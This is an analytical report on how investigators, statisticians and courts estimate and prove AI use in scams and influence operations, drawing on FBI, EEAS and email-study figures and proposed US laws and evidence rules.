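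A few of the new articles contained notes that the model had added. Some showed that the operators wanted a cynical tone about NATO or text that favoured Republicans. Others scored an article's importance, so the operators were probably also using AI to choose stories. One note named OpenAI's GPT-3 as the model that generated the article. This is weaker evidence of which model was used than OpenAI's own records would be, because a model can misidentify itself.

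Two kinds of evidence together make a convincing case that the site used AI. The leftover notes are direct evidence only for the articles that contain them. For the rest, the evidence is the change in how the site produced its articles, which began on the same day as the first note.

Knowing the date also let Wack and colleagues compare the same operation before and after it adopted AI. Afterwards, its daily output was 2.4 times as high and its articles covered a wider range of subjects. The output figure uses the busier part of the earlier period as the baseline, because the site had slowed down in the two months before the change. In a survey of 880 Americans, the newer articles about Ukraine were about as persuasive as the older ones, and readers found the site equally credible. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else, such as the number of staff, changed at the same time.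 Even so, this comparison is much better evidence that AI contributed to an operation than a record of prompts would be.

Operators make similar mistakes outside an article's text. In 2025 Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, found a group of sites that republished Chinese state television's articles without naming the source. One site's code contained an image address suggesting that OpenAI's DALL-E had made the site's logo, along with part of the prompt used to request it. Some pictures still showed the broadcaster's logo.

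CopyCop, a Russia-linked operation that set up more than 200 websites in 2025, has also published articles and headlines with prompts left in them. A leftover prompt reveals AI use even when operators run an open-weight model on their own computers, although it usually won't identify the model.

### Leaked documents and insiders

Leaked documents can reveal plans that never appear in public posts, but some are closer to advertising than to records of what happened. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a Graphika report, describes leaked papers from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that claimed to use AI to profile people and write messages tailored to them. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had not seen convincing evidence of a campaign that worked this way. Goldstein and Lohn also warn that a propaganda firm may exaggerate its use of AI to impress clients.

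Insiders can sometimes provide evidence that an operation did not use AI, something almost no other method can do. If several employees independently describe writing every post themselves, their accounts are stronger evidence than a detector finding no AI-generated text. Journalists have gained inside access by taking jobs at propaganda companies, at some risk to their safety. Intelligence agencies can gain it by hacking an operator's computers, but they don't publish everything they find.

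### Why careless operators dominate the evidence

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed nine influence operations, including CopyCop, and found that AI had made them faster and larger but not more sophisticated. The content often had poor grammar, broken text, stiff synthetic presenters or profile pictures with an AI tool's visible watermark. Most of it attracted little engagement from real users.

The finding about quality is convincing for these nine operations, but their reach is less certain. One network of YouTube channels had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, but some videos had no comments and others had comments that were probably fake. Operators may have bought some views, but real people also watch without commenting. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy cite French investigators who judged that CopyCop had already achieved very high visibility.

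Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe their cases as a representative sample of documented operations. Documented operations are not representative of all operations, because poor content helps get an operation noticed. Suppose 100 careless operations and 100 careful ones use AI, and investigators expose half of the careless ones but only 5% of the careful ones. They will document 55 operations, 50 of them (91%) careless. A reader of their reports could easily conclude that nearly all operators who use AI are careless, although the true share is half.

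More convincing work is sometimes discovered too. Legitimate outlets published the Iranian operators' articles, and DC Weekly's articles remained persuasive after the site began using AI. African news sites also ran articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", the supposed author of many pieces from the pro-Russian account that Meta reported to OpenAI. OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists. OpenAI could identify the Iranian and pro-Russian operators' texts, even though editors had accepted them, because the operators had used ChatGPT.

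Each method of detecting AI-assisted operations misses different operators. Searches for leftover prompts miss those who edit carefully, and a provider's records miss those who use another provider's model or an open-weight one. Undercover reporters are more likely to find operations that hire many people, so they may miss operators who need fewer employees because they rely heavily on AI. Goldstein and Lohn write that governments may be most willing to publish intelligence when it exposes an adversary during a crisis. Combining these methods would reduce the bias, but an operator who edits carefully, has few employees and runs an open-weight model could escape all of them.

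### What providers leave out

Outsiders can check some of a provider's findings. After OpenAI described the Iranian operation without naming the outlets involved, NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the fake journalists on one British site, according to NPR. Anyone can also search for the hashtag from the campaign against Takaichi. But only OpenAI can see most of the prompts, connection records and account details behind its conclusions.

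OpenAI's February report doesn't give a general reason for leaving this evidence out. Privacy explains some of it, since the report hides the identities of scam victims and blurs comments by people who weren't involved. OpenAI may also not want to show operators which clues exposed them. Scammers had already reacted to public discussion of em dashes, so a full list of the signals OpenAI uses could quickly become less useful. The company may also be wary of accusing the wrong organisation. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's June 2026 report traced posts opposing US data centres to a Chinese technology company with several regional government contracts, but did not name it.

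These reasons justify keeping some details private, but the secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. A provider chooses which cases to publish and may prefer those that make its safeguards look effective. It could, without exposing customers or its methods, report how many posts it matched in each operation, how closely the wording agreed, and whether its model wrote, translated or only edited the posts. It could also let an independent examiner see the underlying records in confidence.

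## Estimating how many scams and operations use AI

Researchers can estimate how common AI use is by collecting messages or cases without regard to whether they involve AI, applying a test with known error rates, and correcting the result for those errors. The test can be unreliable on single messages because its errors are predictable across thousands of them. This approach is better than estimating from the operations that investigators expose, which can't give the overall rate because careless operators get caught more often.

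### Correcting the flagged share

Suppose a poor detector flags 60% of AI-made messages and 40% of human ones. An investigator runs it on 10,000 messages, and it flags 4,600. If people had written all the messages, it would have flagged about 4,000, and if AI had written them all, about 6,000. Since 4,600 is 30% of the way from 4,000 to 6,000, AI probably wrote about 30% of the messages, give or take five percentage points for chance. The investigator still can't tell which messages those are, because a flagged message has only a 39% chance of being AI-made.

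The same reasoning works for any test. With *b*, *t* and *f* again standing for the base rate, the true positive rate and the false positive rate, the flagged share *p* is:

*p* = *b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

Solving for *b* gives the corrected share:

*b* = (*p* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For AI use, *t* is hard to determine because it depends on how well operators disguise their messages. The next table shows how *t* affects the estimate when a detector with a 1% false positive rate flags 30% of messages.

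| AI-made messages that the detector catches | True share of AI-made messages |
|---|---|
| 100% | 29% |
| 95% | 31% |
| 75% | 39% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 30% | 100% |

An investigator who knows only the false positive rate can therefore say that AI made at least 29% of the messages, but can't rule out that it made all of them.

When AI use is rare, the false positive rate matters more. If a detector catches 95% of AI-made messages and flags 2% of all messages, the true share of AI-made messages is 1.6% with a false positive rate of 0.5%, 1.1% with a rate of 1%, and zero with a rate of 2%. As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out, the formula for this calculation gives a negative share if the detector flags a smaller percentage of messages than its false positive rate.

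Researchers also have to measure the error rates on enough examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to an AI judge that looked for similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. The judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs. The measured false positive rate was therefore 3.2%, but with so few pairs the real rate could be from under 1% to about 9%. To allow for this, the researchers recalculated their result 10,000 times with randomly varied error rates and papers, and reported the resulting range.

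The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same across the whole collection, but disguising AI text can change them. If AI writes 40% of scam messages one year and a detector catches 95% of those, the detector flags about 39% of all messages. If AI writes 60% the next year but disguise lowers the detection rate to 50%, the flagged share drops to about 30%. An agency that published only the flagged share would report a fall, although AI use had risen by half.

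Researchers can also estimate what share of a collection of texts is AI-written without judging any single text. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) compared how often words appear in texts from before ChatGPT and in texts that a model had rewritten, then calculated which mixture of the two best matched newer collections, including consumer complaints and press releases. In tests on mixtures that were 0% to 25% AI-written, the estimates were off by less than 3.3 percentage points. For the complaints, the researchers made the AI versions by having a model reduce real complaints to bullet points and expand them again. The method could be less accurate for scams if scammers use AI in other ways.

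### The study of malicious emails

The most informative estimate for scams comes from *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran et al., 2025), a study by researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago with the email security company Barracuda Networks. The study analysed hundreds of thousands of emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. Some were ordinary spam, and others were attempts at business email compromise, in which a criminal typically asks a senior person at an organisation, such as the chief financial officer, to transfer money.

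The researchers did not know whether a person or a language model had written each email. They assumed that people had written all the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and treated any detector flags on those emails as false positives. They also generated a varied set of emails with language models to check how much AI text the detectors caught. After calibrating three detectors this way, they ran them on the whole collection.

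All three detectors indicated that AI use had grown steadily since ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise one, Hao and colleagues estimated that by April 2025 language models had generated at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise attempts.

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* reports that the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the others, but conveyed about the same sense of urgency. Some of the spam emails were reworded versions of each other, which suggests that spammers were testing which wording got past filters or attracted more clicks. The researchers concluded that AI had mostly changed the writing rather than the scams themselves.

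Barracuda's summary says AI generated 51% of the spam "rather than a human". That claim goes further than the evidence, since some of the emails may be human drafts that a model polished. The 51% is an estimate of how much of the spam was worded with AI assistance. It doesn't show how many of the scams would have failed without AI.

Cidon, one of the researchers, was "pleasantly surprised" that the team could estimate the share accurately (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*). The researchers also acknowledged that they couldn't be certain about any particular email, because they could see only its content and not how it was made (CybersecAsia). Both statements can be true, for the same reason that the poor detector above could estimate a share.

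### How far to trust the 51%

The assumption that emails sent before ChatGPT were written without AI is fairly safe. A few spammers may already have used earlier language models. If so, the researchers would have counted some AI emails as false positives, making the false positive rate look too high and the estimated share of AI emails too low.

The assumption that the false positive rate stayed the same until 2025 is weaker, because people may be picking up the habits of chatbots. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers at one computing conference, cites evidence from Yakura and colleagues that language models have influenced how people speak. If people's writing is changing too, a detector calibrated on emails from 2022 will wrongly flag more human emails in 2025.

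Academic writing shows how hard it is to measure AI use. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), the detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the abstracts from papers published between 2013 and 2015. Flags on recent abstracts are harder to interpret, because the researchers may have used AI without disclosing it, or people may have started to write more like chatbots. Distinguishing between these explanations would require recent writing by people who certainly had no access to AI, such as essays from supervised exams.

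The next table uses the correction formula to illustrate how much a change in human writing could affect such estimates. Its inputs are flagged shares of 51% and 14% and an assumed 95% detection rate for AI emails. It is not a recalculation of the study.

| False positive rate in 2025 | AI share if the detector flags 51% (spam) | AI share if it flags 14% (business email compromise) |
|---|---|---|
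| 1% | 53% | 14% |
| 5% | 51% | 10% |
| 10% | 48% | 5% |
| 14% | 46% | 0% |

Changes in human writing could therefore explain much or all of the result for business email compromise, but only a small part of the result for spam. The difference between the two also suggests that AI use increased, because flags should have risen by similar amounts in both groups if people in general had started to write like chatbots. However, business email compromise messages that ask for a payment can be very short, and detectors miss more AI use in short texts, so the real difference may be smaller than the reported 51% versus 14%.

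Hao and colleagues measured detection on emails they had generated themselves. Real operators may take more trouble to hide their use of AI, so detectors may miss more of it. This is one reason to read the estimates as minimums.

The collection may not be typical. It contains only emails that Barracuda detected, so if AI helps emails get past filters, the share written with AI is probably higher among the undetected ones. Most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, so the figures may not hold elsewhere.

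The estimate also counts emails, not spammers. Suppose that 10 of 100 spammers use AI and each sends ten times as many emails as each of the others. Those ten would send 53% of all the spam. Since AI makes it easy to produce reworded copies, the share of emails written with AI could be much higher than the share of spammers who use it.

### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from victims, received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) labels 22,364 of those complaints (2.2%) as "AI Related", with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total).

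The label applies if the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". IC3 analysts review complaints where appropriate, but the definition doesn't require anyone to confirm that the criminal used AI. The count can therefore include victims who wrongly suspect a cloned voice, or who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme in which people wrote every message. It can also miss scams that did use AI, because victims who never suspected it usually won't mention it.

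The share varies widely by type of crime.

| Type of crime | All complaints | Complaints that refer to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Fake technical support | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |

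If AI had written 14% of the emails behind the complaints about business email compromise, about 3,500 complaints would have involved AI, but only 135 mentioned it. The comparison is rough because Hao and colleagues studied emails that one company had detected, many of which never fooled anyone. Still, a 25-fold gap is understandable, because a victim who may notice a strange video of a celebrity can hardly notice that a model corrected an email's grammar.

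The FBI relies on victims to detect AI use, and they probably miss most of it. The correction formula can't fix this, because nobody has measured how often victims recognise AI or wrongly suspect it. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that miss most of the faults they look for, reached a similar conclusion about weak tests. A low share from such a test is an undercount of unknown size, and a share of zero gives almost no information about how common AI use is.

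The FBI agrees that victims miss AI use, but one of its arguments for this doesn't work. It notes that investment complaints with a reported link to AI involved $632 million in losses, while all investment fraud cost over $8 billion. It takes this gap to show that many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved, but the same gap would appear if victims always recognised AI and most investment scams didn't use it.

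The loss figures don't show that AI makes scams more profitable either. The average loss was about $40,000 in complaints that referred to AI and $20,699 across all complaints. Much of the difference arises because investment fraud, which is unusually costly, makes up a larger share of the complaints that referred to AI. Among investment complaints, the average loss was about $145,000 for those that referred to AI and $118,500 overall. Among romance and confidence complaints, the average was lower for those that referred to AI, at about $30,000 compared with $40,000 overall.

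The breakdown by type of crime is also incomplete, covering only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints (60%). The corresponding table for all complaints covers 76%.

The FBI notes in its comparison of complaints from people over 60 that it did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024, so the 2025 figures are a starting point and cannot show a trend. If the count rises in 2026, criminals may be using AI more, but victims may also have read more about it.

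### The EU's count of incidents

In March 2026 the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, reported that 147 (27%) of the 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation it had detected in 2025 involved AI, up 259% from 41 in 2024. In the report's foreword, Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, calls the increase exponential, but two yearly figures can't show whether it was.

An incident counts if the operators used AI tools to produce or distribute content. The EEAS lists such uses alongside the figure, including generated articles, cloned voices, pictures, translations and networks of automated accounts. It doesn't say there what test its analysts applied or how certain they had to be. It does describe videos that average viewers could easily recognise as fake and near-identical text templates across languages. If analysts relied on signs like these, they would have missed careful operators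 more often.

| | FBI | EEAS |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Complaints | Incidents, each of which can include many posts |
| What qualifies as AI use | Any reference to AI in the information reported | AI tools that helped to produce or distribute content |
| Main source of the judgement | The person who complains | EEAS analysts |
| Share with AI in 2025 | 2.2% | 27% |
| Number in 2024 | None | 41 |

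The gap between the two percentages doesn't show that propagandists use AI more than scammers do, because the percentages measure such different things. An incident is also much easier to classify as AI-assisted than a single post. The EEAS recorded about 43,000 pieces of content in 2025, or roughly 80 per incident. If AI made 1% of the pieces, and those were scattered at random, about 55% of incidents would contain at least one AI-made piece.

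Mistakes add up in the same way. If analysts checked all 80 pieces in each incident and wrongly attributed 0.5% of the human-made ones to AI, they would count a third of the incidents that involved no AI as AI-assisted. Nobody has published the error rate, so this example shows only that a low error rate per piece can become a high one per incident.

The rise from 41 to 147 could be partly due to analysts looking more closely for AI. Suppose they recognised AI in a quarter of the incidents that involved it in 2024 and in half of them in 2025. The real number would then have grown from 164 to 294, or by 79% instead of 259%. Closer scrutiny could explain the whole rise only if analysts had gone from recognising a quarter of these incidents to recognising about 90%. That much improvement in one year seems unlikely, so AI use among the monitored operations probably increased, but the figures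 can't show by how much.

The share also depends on which incidents are recorded. The EEAS warns that its sample is selective, reflects the focus of its monitoring, and doesn't cover all regions or languages. The platform X accounts for 88% of the recorded content, partly because its data is easier to obtain. If analysts paid more attention in 2025 to operations known for AI videos, the share would have risen even if those operations hadn't changed.

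The EEAS could test these explanations by having the same analysts check a random sample of incidents from both years for AI, without knowing which year each incident came from. If they found AI in a much larger share of the 2024 incidents than first reported, closer scrutiny would explain much of the rise.

The count also shows that analysts did not find AI in every incident attributed to Russia or China, despite the phrase "fully embedded". The EEAS attributed 35% of the incidents, or about 189, to the two countries. Even if all 147 incidents with AI were among those, analysts would have found no AI in about a fifth of the 189. These operators may use AI routinely but not in every incident, or the analysts may have missed some of its use.

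### A vendor's figure traced to its source

In 2025, news sites widely repeated that 82.6% of phishing emails use AI. The figure comes from the *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025) by KnowBe4, which sells anti-phishing training and software. The company based the report on data from one of its own products.

The wording changed as the figure spread:

| Where it appeared | How it described the figure |
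|---|---|
| IoT Insider | 82.6% of the phishing emails analysed "exhibited some use of AI" |
| Cyber Daily's *AI-powered phishing attacks rose sharply in the last 6 months* | 82.6% of phishing emails "now contain AI-generated elements" |
| Security Today's *82 Percent of Phishing Emails Used AI* (2025) | The headline turns the sample into phishing emails in general |
| MediaPost's *Phishing For AI* | Gives the right percentage but dates the start of the sample to 2004 instead of 2024 |

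IoT Insider's version is the most careful, because it limits the claim to the emails KnowBe4 analysed. But "some use of AI" could mean a model wrote the whole email, corrected one sentence or made the logo. "AI-generated elements" is narrower and would exclude an email that AI only helped send. A reader can't correct the figure without a definition of AI use and the error rates of the test behind it.

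MediaPost also quotes a KnowBe4 finding that 92% of polymorphic attacks used AI. In these attacks, criminals send many emails that differ only in small details, which makes them harder for filters to block. A language model can produce these variations, but so can a simple program that swaps names or numbers. Variation alone is therefore weak evidence of AI, and a method that relied on it would overestimate AI use.

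The 82.6% figure could be consistent with Hao and colleagues' estimates, because phishing, spam and business email compromise are different categories. But only Hao and colleagues describe how they used older emails to measure false positives, so their lower figures deserve more weight.

Another popular figure, a 1,265% rise in malicious phishing emails, covers all such emails, not just those AI wrote. *Send to which account?* (2025), a research paper about a chatbot that wastes scammers' time, takes the figure from a trade magazine's article about a report by the security company SlashNext. The article's headline linked the rise to ChatGPT, but criminals may have sent more emails for other reasons, or SlashNext may have detected more of them.

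### Estimating the operations that nobody has found

All these figures cover only emails, complaints or incidents that someone has already collected. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. Ecologists use it to count fish by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose that an AI provider has found 60 AI-assisted influence operations, a social media company has found 50, and 20 operations are on both lists. The provider has therefore found 20 of the social media company's 50, or 40%. If it has also found 40% of all AI-assisted operations, its 60 operations are 40% of the total:

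total ≈ first list × second list / overlap = 60 × 50 / 20 = 150

The two lists include 90 different operations, so about 60 remain undiscovered. Chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 110 to 190.

Both lists must cover the same kind of operation. A provider finds only operations that use AI, while a social media company also finds some that don't. If 30 of the company's 50 operations never used AI, only the other 20 belong in the calculation. Because the provider found all 20, the estimate falls from 150 to 60.

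The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't make an operation more likely to be on the other, which is probably untrue of real lists. Meta and OpenAI share leads, which puts the same operations on both lists, and careless operators are easier for everyone to find. Both problems increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

In the earlier example of 100 careless and 100 careful operations, investigators exposed half of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones. If two investigators did this separately, each would list 55 operations, and about 25 would be on both lists, nearly all of them careless. The formula would give a total of about 120 instead of 200.

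Missed matches between the lists can make the estimate too high instead. Companies often give the same operation different names or describe different parts of it. If the investigators in the first example recognised only 15 of the 20 shared operations, their estimate would rise from 150 to 200.

No calculation from the two lists can account for operations that neither investigator could have found. If the 100 careful operations run open-weight models on their own computers and leave no trace on the platform, each list will contain 50 careless operations, with 25 on both. The formula then gives a total of 100, which leaves out all the careful operations. A third list, such as one from undercover reporters, would help only if some of the careful operations could appear on it.

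## Laws and rules that depend on proof of AI use

Most laws and platform rules against scams and influence operations apply whether or not the operators used AI. A few existing and proposed rules add consequences for using AI, so enforcing them requires proof of AI use. Operators who hide their use of AI can escape these added consequences, but they are still subject to the rules against deception.

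### Heavier penalties for using AI

US Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced the *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* in November 2025. Under the bill, anyone who commits mail or wire fraud "with the assistance of artificial intelligence" would face a fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison, or both. For bank fraud, the limits would be $2 million and 30 years. Existing law already allows those prison terms, so the bill mainly raises fines. Most people convicted of mail or wire fraud now face a fine of up to $250,000, or twice the gain or loss if that is more. PolicySoup's *H.R. 6306 (119th) Bill Overview* nevertheless describes the bill as increasing some prison terms.

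The bill doesn't specify how much the AI must contribute. It uses a 2020 law's broad definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people set. A prosecutor could therefore seek the higher fine for a scammer who used a chatbot only to correct his spelling.

PolicySoup still listed the bill as before the House Judiciary Committee in June 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. The *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists a 2024 version of the bill as defunct.

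Under the Biden administration, the U.S. Department of Justice also told prosecutors to seek longer prison terms for crimes that AI had made "significantly more dangerous". It asked the Sentencing Commission, which writes advisory guidelines for federal judges, for a sentencing increase specific to AI misuse. According to Law360's *DOJ Gets Crash Course In AI As Attys Brace For Crackdown*, the increase would have covered anyone who used AI to prepare a crime, commit it or avoid arrest, without requiring proof of special skill. Prosecutors could prove such use with a log of prompts, but the log would not prove that AI had made the crime more dangerous.

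The U.S. Sentencing Guidelines already recommend longer sentences for fraud by "sophisticated means", defined as especially complex or intricate conduct. In December 2025, the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025) proposed a new definition that would have included unusual uses of "advanced or emerging technologies". Washington Legal Foundation's *Proposed Amendments to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) objected that if the Commission meant AI, it should name AI and explain why AI makes a difference. Otherwise, the foundation argued, a future fraudster might get a longer sentence for driving a newly fuel-efficient car. The foundation accepted longer sentences for methods that increase a fraud's scale or make it harder to detect.

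The Commission did not adopt the new definition when it voted in April 2026. *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* (Bishop, 2026) reports that it did propose implementing newly mandated increases for crimes involving drones. Penalties can therefore depend on the technology used, but witnesses can't see a chatbot editing an email as they can see a drone. The Commission's *Federal Register Notice of Final 2026-2027 Priorities* (2026) doesn't mention AI, though it leaves room for changes in response to new laws.

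### Rules that apply with or without AI

To convict someone of wire fraud, US prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to defraud and used electronic communications to do it. A romance scammer who types every message commits the same offence as one who automates the conversation.

Platform rules on coordinated fake accounts work similarly. Under Meta's rules, the articles that the International Burke Institute copied and misattributed are as relevant as the posts it generated with ChatGPT.

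Governments can also sanction influence operators without proving AI use. In December 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation. The Treasury said the centre had used generative AI to produce disinformation and had built its own server to run the tools, but the sanctions did not depend on that claim because their legal ground was interference in that year's US presidential election.

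| Rule | What someone has to show | Must they prove AI use? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fraud Deterrence Act | Fraud committed with AI assistance | Yes, for the AI-specific fines | Before a House committee in June 2026 |
| Sentencing increase for AI misuse | AI use in preparing, committing or concealing a crime | Yes | Requested in 2024, not adopted |
| EU duty to disclose deepfakes | AI made or altered the content | Yes | In force since August 2026 |
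| "Sophisticated means" increase | Especially complex or intricate conduct | No | In force |
| US wire fraud law | Intent to defraud, and electronic communications | No | In force |
| Meta's rule on influence networks | Coordinated deception about who is behind the accounts | No | In force |
| US sanctions for election interference | Foreign interference in an election | No | Used in December 2024 |

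### How much proof each decision needs

How certain a decision-maker should be depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that an accusation is true, *W* the cost of acting on it wrongly, and *M* the cost of failing to act when it is true. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, and not acting has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is therefore the better choice when:

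*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which matches the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". The 18th-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, his ratio gives a threshold of 10/11, or 91%. (Courts don't define "beyond reasonable doubt" as a percentage.)

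| Decision | Standard | Evidence of AI use that could suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction for a crime that includes AI use | Beyond reasonable doubt | Prompts on a seized phone, a provider's records that match the messages, or an accomplice's testimony |
| Longer sentence within the existing maximum | Usually more likely than not | The same, or possibly a detector result with suitable error rates |
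| Civil liability that depends on AI use | More likely than not | The same, or a watermark with a low false positive rate |
| Account removal | The platform's own rules | None needed if the accounts are deceptive |
| Public accusation against a state | No fixed legal standard | AI use alone can't identify the state |
| Official statistics | No standard for single items | A detector with measured error rates, run on a representative sample |

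In US criminal cases, the standard of proof also depends on how a legislature writes the penalty. Under Supreme Court rulings from 2000 and 2012, a jury must find beyond reasonable doubt almost any fact that raises the maximum prison term or a substantial maximum fine. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act would usually make AI assistance one of those facts. If the Sentencing Commission instead added AI use to its guidelines, a judge could normally decide whether AI was used on the lower standard, and the added punishment might be longer in practice.

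### Detector results in court

US federal courts judge expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. A scientist's testimony about a detector's score would have to meet these requirements. It is less clear whether they apply when a police officer with no knowledge of the software pastes a message into a website and prints the result.

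A proposed Rule 707 would close that gap by applying the same requirements to machine output offered without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) compares the problem to facial recognition evidence from a witness who only "pressed the button". A text detector is an AI system, so the rule would cover its output about a scam message even if a person wrote the message.

The draft drew more than 70 written comments, according to Baker Botts, a law firm. Some groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, told the committee that courts already face this problem, especially in criminal cases. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes objections that the rule would favour litigants who can afford experts and that Rule 702 already covers such evidence.

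In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule yet and wrote a new draft, which would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence. A judge could accept other proof only "in exceptional circumstances", although some commenters had argued that unbiased validation tests should be enough. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's project on AI rules, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

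The evidence for Pangram would probably look strongest for an undisguised English article of several hundred words, since outside tests found very few false positives on similar text. An expert would struggle to defend a score for a 40-word message, which is below Pangram's minimum length, or for a machine-translated German post, which Pangram doesn't claim to judge accurately. The other side could run a second detector, and the two might disagree, as Pangram and GPTZero did on some newspaper articles.

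Under Ontario's proposed rules for civil cases, a court could require anyone offering acknowledged AI-generated evidence to identify the system, its training data and its prompts, and to show that the evidence is reliable (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*). A company that keeps its detector's training data secret might find this difficult. The rules would also presume that undisclosed AI-generated evidence, such as a deepfake, is inadmissible. This presumption would apply only after a court found that AI made the material, so it would depend on the same uncertain tests.

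The US committee is considering a separate rule for alleged deepfakes. As Baker Botts describes one proposal, the party challenging a recording would first have to offer some evidence that AI fabricated it. The other party would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than the present one. Judges would have to decide whether a detector's flag is enough evidence to trigger that requirement. If it were, a party using the best commercial video detector in Chandra and colleagues' test could trigger it for about one in five genuine videos like those tested.

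Courts can sometimes identify a fake without a detector. In September 2025, California judge Victoria Kolakowski dismissed *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake of a witness. She cited the witness's unnatural speech and expressions and problems with the file's metadata. Such checks might not catch a more convincing fake.

### One flagged message, three decisions

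Suppose that a quarter of ordinary English messages of a few hundred words are AI-made, and that a detector flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest. If it flags a message, there is about a 97% chance that AI made it. How useful that probability is depends on the decision being made.

A platform wants to know whether the account belongs to an influence operation. Suppose 2% of accounts do, and AI makes 60% of their messages. The detector would flag about 57% of the operation's messages and 25% of everyone else's. A prosecutor wants a longer sentence for a convicted scammer who sent the message. A government wants to accuse a state that it already considers 30% likely to be responsible. Suppose AI makes 80% of that state's messages and 60% of the other suspects' messages.

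| Decision | What the decision-maker needs to know | Probability before the flag | After the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the account | Whether it belongs to an operation | 2% | 5% |
| Lengthen the sentence | Whether AI made the message | 25% | 97% |
| Accuse the state | Whether it ran the operation | 30% | 36% |

If the platform removed every flagged account, about 95 of every 100 removals would affect people outside the operation. Some of them might lose customers or contacts while they appealed. Leaving a real operation in place could expose many people to deception, but the platform doesn't have to rely on AI use to decide which accounts to remove. A login pattern 200 times as common among the operation's accounts as among others would raise the probability that an account belongs to the operation from 2% to about 80%.

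The detector is most useful for the sentencing decision. Suppose the guidelines added two levels for AI use, the same increase as for sophisticated means. For a first-time offender at offence level 20, the recommended range would rise from 33–41 months to 41–51 months. Of every 100 scammers sentenced on the detector's evidence, about three would get eight to ten extra months for using AI when they hadn't. If only 5% of comparable scam messages were AI-made, that number would rise to about 17. Failing to prove AI use does less harm, because the court still punishes the fraud. The formula above therefore suggests a threshold well above 50%, although sentencing judges can usually decide on the balance of probabilities.

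A government that accuses the wrong state of running an influence operation could impose unjustified sanctions or provoke retaliation, and its later accusations could be less credible. If it waits, the responsible state may escape blame for a time, but platforms can still remove the accounts. A flag for AI use that raises the probability that a particular state is responsible from 30% to 36% does very little to justify accusing it. The government would need evidence about the people behind the accounts, such as payments, infrastructure or internal documents.

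### Whether AI-specific penalties would help

In *AI fraud bill seeks to criminalize deepfakes of federal officials* (2025), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Dunn argues for his bill by saying that "our laws must keep up" with AI. AI can make fraud cheaper and help one person deceive more victims, so the old penalties may deter less. In their review *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues cite a Microsoft figure that AI-enabled phishing achieved click rates of up to 54%, compared with about 12% for traditional campaigns. This exaggerates the typical difference because it compares a maximum with an ordinary rate, but even a much smaller advantage could matter across millions of messages.

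Sentencing rules already account for much of this harm. Under the table that the Sentencing Commission adopted in April 2026, a loss of more than $750,000 but less than $2 million adds 14 levels, seven times the increase for sophisticated means. If AI helps a scammer steal more, his sentence rises even if no one proves that he used it. The guidelines also count the loss a defendant intended, so they can cover a large scam that police stop early. The best remaining argument for a special penalty is that it might discourage scammers from adopting AI.

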